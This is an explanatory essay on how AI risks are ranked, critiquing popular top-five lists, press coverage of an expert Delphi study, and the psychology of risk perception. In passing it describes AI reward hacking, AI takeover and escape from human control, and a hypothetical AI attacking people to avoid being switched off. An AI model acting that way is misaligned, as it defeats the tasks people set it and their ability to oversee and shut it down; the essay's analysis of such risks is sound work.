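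Several entries are more about fear than damage. The entry on driverless cars notes that many Americans wouldn't want to ride in them, which is evidence of distrust but not of danger. The entry on scam calls describes a parent's first moment of panic, then notes that a quick check with the child can expose the trick. Hallucinations, where a chatbot makes things up, have a single place on the list even though Partnership on AI considers them fairly harmless in homework and frightening in therapy.

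This is reasonable for a list that ranks risks by how terrifying they are and that its makers call "completely unscientific", but it would be a poor guide to expected harm. AI cyberattacks come fourth in the written list, just after bots filling the internet and AI models running out of good data, while the Delphi experts put weapons and cyberattacks among their most severe risks.

A list can also be broader than its title suggests. The blog post *Every Way AI Might Kill Us (and what we can do)* covers biased software, leaks of personal data, romantic attachment to chatbots and the loss of life's meaning. Most of these wouldn't kill many people, though they may be serious.

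The LessWrong post *Ranking the endgames of AI development* chooses its items more carefully. It starts from as many long-run futures as possible, then separates them with yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone builds superintelligence, whether AI takes control of the planet's resources, and whether it kills everyone. Every future should fall on some branch of the resulting tree, which makes gaps easier to find than in a list written from memory.

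The tree still depends on where the author sets each threshold. "Kill everyone" means that the population falls by more than 99.9% in the century after an AI takeover. With 8 billion people today, almost 8 million could survive an outcome in which "everyone dies". If they could rebuild, Parfit would see an enormous difference between that future and extinction, but the ranking puts both in the same place.

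### What first place means

In *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, a widely republished Australian Human Rights Institute article from September 2026, AI professor Toby Walsh orders five scenarios roughly from the vaguest to the most precise. He argues that this is also the order from least to most probable, which makes number one the least likely, although readers usually expect the first item in a top five to be the worst or the most likely. Every scenario is meant to end in extinction, so they are equally severe and can only be ranked by likelihood.

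The first entry in one popular ranking is that a superintelligent AI would kill us in some way we can't foresee. The second is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns all matter, including people, into paperclips. Later entries include an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war that AI sets off.

Walsh gives no probabilities, but readers can check his reasons. The paperclip AI, for instance, would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protests. Walsh fairly points out that intelligence isn't the same as power, but this argument assumes that the AI would act openly and obey the courts. The low rank of the unforeseeable scenario is also doubtful. It covers every method that nobody has thought of, so it could be more likely than any one precise story. Precision is a weak reason to think a scenario likely, especially since people tend to find detailed stories more believable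 than they should.

The meaning of the order changed as other outlets retold it. In its summary, *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal uses the phrase "Five Most Likely Scenarios" in the headline, though the article correctly explains that Walsh goes from the least to the most plausible. Anyone who reads only the headline and the first entry will think the unforeseeable scenario is the most likely of the five, when Walsh considers it the least likely.

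*Every Way AI Might Kill Us* also lists its risks roughly from least to most worrying, because the later ones are harder to solve in theory and the earlier ones are already visible. Neither reason is a measure of severity. A harm that is easy to solve in theory can still kill many people if nobody solves it, and a harm doesn't become milder when people notice it.

Each entry has a paragraph headed "How bad is it?", but the author answers a different question in different places:

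- For bias, the answer includes a worst case, in which drones with poorly trained facial recognition kill large numbers of civilians.
- For leaks of personal data, it is how much AI adds, since earlier technologies already made mass data collection possible.
- For reward hacking, where an AI system finds a way to score well without doing its task, it is how easily developers can detect the problem.
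- For AI companions, it includes how many people are exposed: 72% of teenagers have used one.

Worst-case harm and the number of people exposed are both worth knowing, but risks can't be ranked together when some are measured one way and some the other. For example, the worst case for bias can't be compared with the number of teenagers who use AI companions, because most of those teenagers may come to no harm.

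#### Ranking outcomes without probabilities

The LessWrong ranking avoids this problem by comparing only how desirable each future would be. The order reflects the personal preferences of its writer, who describes their views as largely utilitarian. The top-ranked of the 12 futures is one in which superintelligent AI serves society and respects animals and other conscious beings. A world without superintelligence ranks third. The last five are below.

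| Rank | Endgame | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | AI tyranny | AI takes over, and people live on in worse conditions than today |
| 9 | Major catastrophe | A disaster sets technology back for at least a century |
| 10 | Everyone dies | The population falls by more than 99.9% |
| 11 | S-risk | AI takes over and keeps people who would prefer to die |
| 12 | Hyper risk | AI deliberately maximises human suffering |

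The ranking does not reflect how likely each of these is, and the author notes that some are extremely unlikely. The last one, for example, would require someone to build a fully aligned AI and accidentally reverse its goal with a misplaced minus sign. A reader who mistook the list for a ranking of risks might think this accident was the greatest danger from AI.

The list ranks severity more clearly than most, though its definitions produce some odd results. A world counts as good on balance if more than half its people would rather be alive than dead, so almost 4 billion of today's 8 billion people could wish they were dead and the world would still count as good on balance. A commenter also pointed out that a major catastrophe is an event from which humanity might recover, while the other entries describe the state the world ends up in. The author agreed that the catastrophe entry was an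 outlier. If recovery is likely and tyranny is permanent, anyone who cares about the long-run future should swap places 8 and 9.

A ranking of outcomes can settle some choices without numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose a safety measure would move 5 percentage points of probability from "everyone dies" to "AI tyranny" and change nothing else. Anyone who accepts the ranking should prefer to have the measure, however far apart they think the two outcomes are. Now suppose a different measure would move 5 points from "everyone dies" to the best future, but also 1 point from "no superintelligence" to "s-risk". Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse an s-risk is than the other outcomes, which a ranking doesn't show.

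### Probabilities without a method

A list can also put a number on each scenario without explaining where the numbers came from. Suppose a magazine publishes six doomsday stories and gives them a 5%, 20%, 25%, 40%, 50% and 70% chance of causing "doom" within 50 years.

The six numbers imply that the chance of doom is about 95% if the stories are independent and 70% if they overlap as much as possible. Anyone who believes all six therefore has to believe that doom is more likely than not. As with the Delphi figures, adding the numbers, which total 210%, doesn't give the chance of doom.

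The probabilities mean little unless "doom" refers to the same outcome in every story. Experts on the 2026 forecasting panel gave a 62% chance that an event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion would happen by 2050, but only a 5% chance, even with rapid AI progress, that more than a tenth of humanity would die. An estimate of 70% might therefore be unremarkable for the first outcome but would be extreme for the second.

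The length of the period also matters. If the yearly risk is constant, a 70% chance over 50 years is about 11% over five years, roughly half the Delphi experts' figure for dangerous capabilities.

Some journalists acknowledge how weak such numbers are. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collects estimates of p(doom) from well-known people: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Scribner warns that there is no scientific way to determine the odds and that people mean different things by doom, and quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Given these warnings, readers have little reason to conclude that Musk is more worried than Hinton, even though Musk's figure is at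 the top of Hinton's range.

A popular article can avoid the shifting definition by keeping to one outcome. In Scientific American, a researcher at RAND, an American research organisation, describes asking whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. The team counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of society. They concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible, and that nuclear weapons couldn't do it.

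The three threats are comparable because each has to meet the same test. But the team asked only whether AI could succeed if it tried, and deliberately left out how likely it is to try. To get the chance of extinction by this route, a ranker would have to multiply the chance that AI tries by the chance that it succeeds if it does.

### How the Delphi study became a top five

The Delphi study reached the public mostly as a list of five risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, from July 2026, opens with a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do mass harm "that could kill millions". The study defines a catastrophe more broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Axios gives this definition a few lines later, after readers have already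 seen the reference to millions of deaths.

The 2026 panel's forecasts imply that cybercrime alone could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. The experts didn't record which kind of harm they had in mind, so nobody can tell how much of the one-in-five figure is about deaths.

The opening also joins two of the study's categories, dangerous capabilities and weapons, with "or". Each has roughly a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 42.5%. Axios therefore exaggerated the harm but gave a probability close to the lowest possible.

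#### Choosing by one measure and sorting by another

Saeri and colleagues selected the five risks by average severity and listed each one's chance of catastrophe in the next column. Axios kept the same five but ordered them by chance of catastrophe. It then called them the five risks with the highest potential for catastrophe in its headline and wrongly reported that they stood out with higher probabilities, though the risks with the highest average severity aren't necessarily the ones most likely to be catastrophic.

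Ranked by chance of catastrophe, false information would be seventh at best, because misalignment and governance failure both score higher. Misalignment, at about 17%, is the most important risk missing from the chart of five risks. In September, Scribner reused that chart in an article on how AI could kill us all, which discusses at length how AI systems might escape human control. The chart has bars for unfair distribution of benefits and false information but none for misalignment, the category closest to the article's subject.

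Three of the five harms on Axios's list still had a chance above 10% when the experts assumed sensible precautions, but Axios reports that all five did. Competitive dynamics fell to 7%, and false information also fell below 10%. Environmental harm and inequality should have replaced them on the list.

Part of the confusion began closer to the study, in Burnham's article for MIT's business school, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Burnham correctly introduces the five as the risks with the highest expected severity, but a few paragraphs later calls them the risks "most likely to produce the most severe harms", which is a different measure. A reporter working from that sentence could reasonably have written the Axios headline.

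#### From a probability to a share of experts

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) retells the Axios story under a headline in which "One In Five" scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The 21.5% is an average probability of catastrophe, but the headline turns it into a share of scientists and replaces catastrophe with dangerous capabilities. This also makes the experts sound much less worried, since the other four in five would presumably doubt that AI could develop such capabilities.

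The article calls the five risks the experts' "top five concerns". The study measured concern with a separate question, and the answers were different.

| Place | Average severity | Chosen as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics | Power centralisation |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Disinformation and influence |
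| 4 | Power centralisation | Loss of consensus reality |
| 5 | False information | Dangerous capabilities |

Only three risks are in both columns. The gap can be much wider further down the rankings, where overreliance on AI, for example, came 8th by concern and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about things the severity scale leaves out.

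### What popular rankings do well

Far more people will read a top five than a Delphi study with 24 categories and many supplementary files, and five items are much easier to compare than 24. Walsh's list appeared in an Indian newspaper and on the entertainment site Bored Panda. In the same month, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) covered several of the same dangers.

Popular lists are usually more concrete, too. "Lack of capability or robustness", a category in the Delphi study, means little to most people, while a therapy chatbot that invents facts is easy to understand and argue about. Concrete entries can also include practical advice. The Horror Index suggests checking on the child after a suspicious call, and *Every Way AI Might Kill Us* gives possible defences against every risk.

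Short lists can be accurate. The Axios article opens with a 33-word sentence, and this more accurate version is the same length: "Without new safeguards, experts see a one-in-five chance that dangerous AI capabilities will kill over a million people, cost over $100 billion or do comparable damage by 2030, according to an MIT study."

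## How vividness shapes the order

People with no past cases to count often judge a risk by how easily and vividly they can picture it. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s, mostly with familiar dangers such as floods and disease. A vivid picture can change how likely a harm seems, how bad it seems, or both. It doesn't always move a danger up the ranking. Picturing the victims, for example, can make extinction seem only slightly worse than a disaster that leaves survivors.

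### Deaths that come easily to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues gave 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group. For each pair, participants chose the cause they thought killed more Americans and estimated how many times more.

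| Pair | Actual deaths | Students' average estimate | Students who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and homicide | Suicide 1.3 times as common | Homicide about 5 times as common | 32% |
| Stroke and all accidents | Stroke 1.85 times as common | Accidents 25 times as common | 20% |
| Asthma and tornadoes | Asthma 21 times as common | Tornadoes about 3 times as common | 42% |

The League members did better on asthma, where 68% chose correctly, but about as badly on the other two pairs. Newspaper coverage was an obvious explanation. The local paper that the team analysed reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although homicides were 23% less common. Participants also generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones.

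The idea that news coverage distorts people's estimates has only partly held up. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the original estimates together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. In all three, the media over-reported dramatic deaths, but only the original participants overestimated them. Across all three, people's estimates followed deaths in their own social circles much more closely than deaths reported in the media. The samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), but most of the eight other sets of estimates Pachur checked also showed no sign of the bias.

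This is less reassuring for speculative risks. Nobody has died in an AI takeover, so people can't judge that risk from deaths among people they know and have to rely on news, films and arguments. Pachur studied only causes of death with known statistics. He adds that the media may still affect how concerned people are, even when their estimates of deaths are sound.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

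Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, because every case that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one. People often judge the longer story more probable anyway, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 students in 1982 about the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. Their average was 3.1%, although an earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood.

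Professional forecasters made a bigger mistake. At a conference that summer, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the short statement to mean a break without an invasion. It is harder to rule out that the mention of Poland may have alerted some forecasters to a route they hadn't considered, in which case the mistake was the other group's low estimate for the short statement. But this can't explain every case, because people also rate the more detailed statement as more likely when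 they see both. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. That share was 50% when the finding added that he had done it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Stories about AI often include a motive too. An AI system attacking people to stop them from switching it off may sound more likely than one attacking people for any reason.

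#### One AI story, multiplied out

Suppose criminals steal a powerful AI model and use it to black out a region in winter. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model that can disable a power grid | 60% | 60% |
| Criminals steal the model | 20% | 12% |
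| They use it to attack a grid in winter | 25% | 3% |
| The power stays off for two weeks | 20% | 0.6% |
| More than 1,000 people die | 50% | 0.3% |
| The thieves had bribed an employee who was in debt | 10% | 0.03% |
| The attack came during a snowstorm | 20% | 0.006% |

Each step is plausible, but the chance that they all happen is about 1 in 17,000. The indebted employee and the snowstorm make the story easier to picture but 50 times less probable. They add nothing to the death toll in the fifth row, so a ranker should leave them out.

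The 0.3% covers only one route to a deadly blackout. A government might launch the attack, or the criminals might use a model that anyone can download. If there were 20 routes as likely as this one, and no two could happen together, the total probability would be 6%. Someone who judges the danger from a single gripping story can therefore underestimate it even while overestimating how likely that story is. Tversky and Kahneman similarly warn that thinking in scenarios makes people favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over equally probable ones that could happen in many unlikely ways.

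### When naming the parts raises the total

People tend to give an outcome a higher probability when someone lists the ways it could happen. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler showed this in 1994 by asking students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group put the chance of a natural cause at 58%. Another group judged the same category in parts and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

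If naming a category's parts reminds people of cases they had forgotten, the total rises, whereas the earlier point about splitting categories assumed that it stays the same. A survey with one entry for AI-aided crime and four for loss of control could then exaggerate loss of control as a whole while making each of its four parts look minor.

The higher total may be the more accurate one. The students who gave 58% were too low, since natural causes account for roughly nine in ten American deaths. AI risks have no such record to check estimates against, so the safest course is to divide all of them into equally fine parts, or to ask half the participants about the whole and half about the parts and publish both answers.

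### More victims, or a higher probability, with little more concern

Expected harm doubles when the number of victims doubles, but people's concern often hardly changes, a pattern called scope neglect. In a 1992 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People who read that 2,000 birds drowned each year offered $80 on average. The average was $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000.

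Kahneman argues that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how they feel about it. They may also have seen the payment as a donation to a good cause, for which a fixed sum is sensible. Either way, their answers can't be used to work out how much worse 200,000 bird deaths are than 2,000. A survey of concern about AI has the same weakness if people picture similar scenes for a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills a billion.

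Strong emotion can also make people neglect probability. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine that they might lose $20. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of this and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. Others imagined a painful but harmless electric shock, and would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Going from a 1% to a 99% chance multiplied the payment by 18 for the money but only by about 1.4 for the shock.

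If both patterns applied to the same danger, 100 times as many victims would raise concern by 10%, as with the birds, and 99 times the probability would raise it by about 40%. Concern would grow less than 1.6-fold while expected harm grew 9,900-fold. These experiments concerned birds and shocks, so the exact figures won't carry over to AI, but they show how a ranking based on concern could stay almost the same while estimates of likelihood and deaths changed enormously.

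### Dread and unfamiliarity

Concern about a danger also depends on what kind of danger it is. Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and League members put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. League members put X-rays 22nd, while experts put them 7th. The experts' order closely followed the number of deaths per year, but the other groups' order did not, even though they knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year.

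To find out what else mattered, the researchers had people rate each hazard on qualities such as how new it was and whether those exposed had chosen it. This method became known as the psychometric paradigm. The ratings fell into two main groups:

- **Dread** covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly, unfair or imposed on them.
- **Unfamiliarity** covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science.

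Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity had less effect on these judgments.

Surveys suggest that the public does not put an AI takeover first, although it would presumably score high on both too. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that concerns centre on lost jobs, privacy and loss of control. In one survey it covers, which dates from before ChatGPT, 53% of people worldwide expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created.

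Hoes and Gilardi (2025) collected more detailed ratings for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In June 2024, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks and immediate ones, such as bias and misinformation. They considered AI less capable of causing the existential harms and those harms less likely within ten years, but rated the impact of the two kinds about equally. The equal impact ratings are odd if existential harm includes the end of humanity, and may be another case of scope neglect. The ten-point scale could also explain them, because someone who gives mass unemployment an 8 has only two points left for extinction.

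These surveys measured worry, likelihood and impact, not dread and unfamiliarity themselves, so they don't refute Slovic's account. People may dread an AI takeover and still rank it low because they don't expect one soon.

Averages can hide splits among the public, as they can among experts. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) criticises most research on attitudes to AI for this reason, and argues that researchers should look for groups of people who share a pattern of concerns.

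Campaigners care about vividness because they want to mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has failed to do this, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They say messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Several of them work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI, and a message that moves people to act needn't describe the greatest danger.

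### Picturing the victims of extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's claim about how most people compare extinction with near-extinction. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

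The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second step, from 80% to 100%. Some participants read a changed version of the question. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
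| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors go on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the future. The zebra and childlessness versions both make the thought of people dying less vivid, and more participants who read them found extinction uniquely bad. The evidence for this part of the explanation is weaker in the American sample, where the childlessness version's effect could have been due to chance.

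The reminder is the best evidence that people had overlooked something, because it mostly drew attention to the consequences of extinction and survival. Participants given the happy future were told that things will turn out wonderfully, so they may have changed their answers because the facts had changed. The original answer also need not be an error, since the first step is the greater one on a person-affecting view.

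The way a survey asks about extinction can also affect how much priority people give to preventing it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. A separate group of 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues. On average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

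Respondents ranked extinction low even though they thought it possible. The median American put its chance this century at 5%, and the median person in a Chinese sample of 143 put it at 15%. But they thought the chance would have to reach 30% and 40%, respectively, before preventing extinction became the top priority. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than car crashes would cause in a century at their present rate of a little over a million a year.

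### Overreliance in the Delphi study

Overreliance, where people trust AI systems too much or use them unsafely, ranked 8th by concern in the Delphi study but 20th by severity. One of the two explanations Saeri and colleagues suggest, that the severity scale omits some harms, is plausible here. The scale covers harms such as deaths, financial losses and privacy violations, but not people losing the ability to think or decide for themselves. An expert concerned about that loss could rank overreliance high without expecting it to cause much of the harm the scale covers.

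The other explanation, that risks outside an expert's own field seem more striking, is hard to test with the published results, because different groups answered the two questions. All the experts could choose any of the 24 risks as a concern, but only those who knew a risk well rated its severity. Suppose that 60 of 200 experts know overreliance well and none of them puts it in their top three, while 40 of the other 140 do. Then 20% of all the experts would choose overreliance as a concern, although nobody who rated its severity did. The difference in who answered would explain the gap, without any expert having answered inconsistently.

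The questions also differ, in that one asks which risks an expert is most concerned about "causing harm" and the other asks how likely each level of harm is. A person can reasonably be more concerned about a moderate harm that is almost certain than about a severe one that is unlikely.

Vividness is therefore only one possible cause of overreliance's rank. Overreliance isn't dramatic, but most experts have probably watched a student or colleague accept a chatbot's wrong answer, so examples come to mind easily. This kind of vividness could raise its rank, while dread would more likely lower it. Comparing the concerns of experts who rated overreliance with those of experts who didn't would help to separate these explanations, and Saeri and colleagues have made their data public.

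### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Some critics think that stories about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this argument and called for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

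Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and all the others were American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to resemble those of the *New York Times*.

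If existential stories distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate risks lower than the control group did. The table shows how much their ratings differed.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate risks | Difference | Reliable after correcting for the many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| Second | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
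| Second | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Third | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| Third | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| Third | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

Only the lower impact rating in the second experiment supports the critics, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. The only clearly reliable difference was in the opposite direction. After reading about existential risks, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm too.

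Existential headlines did, however, narrow the gap between existential and immediate risks. They raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, compared with 0.18 and 0.12 for immediate harm. Immediate risks still ranked higher, but enough such stories could in principle reverse the order without making anyone less worried about bias or misinformation.

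A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, accepts the result and treats it as typical. It argues that one worry sometimes displaces another, but that people should generally doubt claims that this has happened. It objects to the wording Hoes used to announce the paper, which contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom".

The experiments measured opinions after a single reading, but much of the dispute is about money and political attention, which are limited in a way that worry isn't. If a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year and gives three to extinction, it has three fewer for everything else, even if its members are as worried about discrimination as before. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes claims only that talk of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

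### What fear can add to a death count

Slovic argued that the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out, so he didn't regard dread as a mistake. Suppose that mountaineering and pollution from a factory each kill ten people a year. The climbers chose the danger and enjoy the sport, while the factory's neighbours neither chose the pollution nor enjoy it. Many people would want the government to deal with the factory first, even knowing that the death tolls are equal.

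Some AI risks have several of the qualities that people dread. A surveillance system may harm people who never agreed to it and gain nothing from it. A loss of control over AI might be impossible to undo, which is also how Bostrom's grid separates terminal harms from endurable ones. If people fear such outcomes for these reasons, their fear is partly a judgement about severity, and a ranking that ignores it is incomplete.

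Dread is still poor evidence of likelihood. The irreversibility of an AI takeover is a reason to grade it as severe, but doesn't make it more likely. Adding a dread score to expected harm would also count some deaths twice, because people dread hazards partly for the number they could kill. The Carnegie Mellon ranking method handles this better by keeping such qualities separate.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that vivid scenarios can also stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a real route to a diplomatic crisis. Someone ranking risks can use stories to find routes that a list has missed, and then estimate the probability of the whole outcome without the colourful details.

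### Corrections that researchers have tested

The simplest correction is to warn people about their biases. In the last of the five experiments in their causes-of-death study, Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants about the biases and instructed them to avoid them, but the participants' estimates didn't improve.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can work better. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second group got the higher figure from 65% of students. When they asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made that mistake. Counting men probably makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. A survey on AI could ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures a blackout kills over 1,000 people, and in how many of those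 the cause is a stolen model.

Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of getting people to take the scale of extinction into account. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million would have to be before reducing it became society's top priority. They then answered the same question about extinction. Someone who considered only expected deaths would set a threshold 8,000 times lower for the world than for the city. The exercise lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% in the control group to 9.5%. But when these participants weighed extinction against issues such as healthcare and education, they gave it almost the same priority as the control group did.

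The second was a 10- to 15-minute lesson in multiplying probability by harm, with practice questions. The researchers then told participants to use the method in the rest of the survey. Most understood it, since 85% got at least two of the three practice questions right. Yet the 568 participants in this experiment gave extinction the same priority whether or not they had taken the lesson. Those who had taken it put the chance of extinction lower, at a median of 5%, compared with 12% among those who had not.

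Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, may already have been reasoning roughly this way, or may have had fairly fixed priorities. If the last explanation is right, better estimates of likelihood and severity will do little to change how the public ranks extinction.
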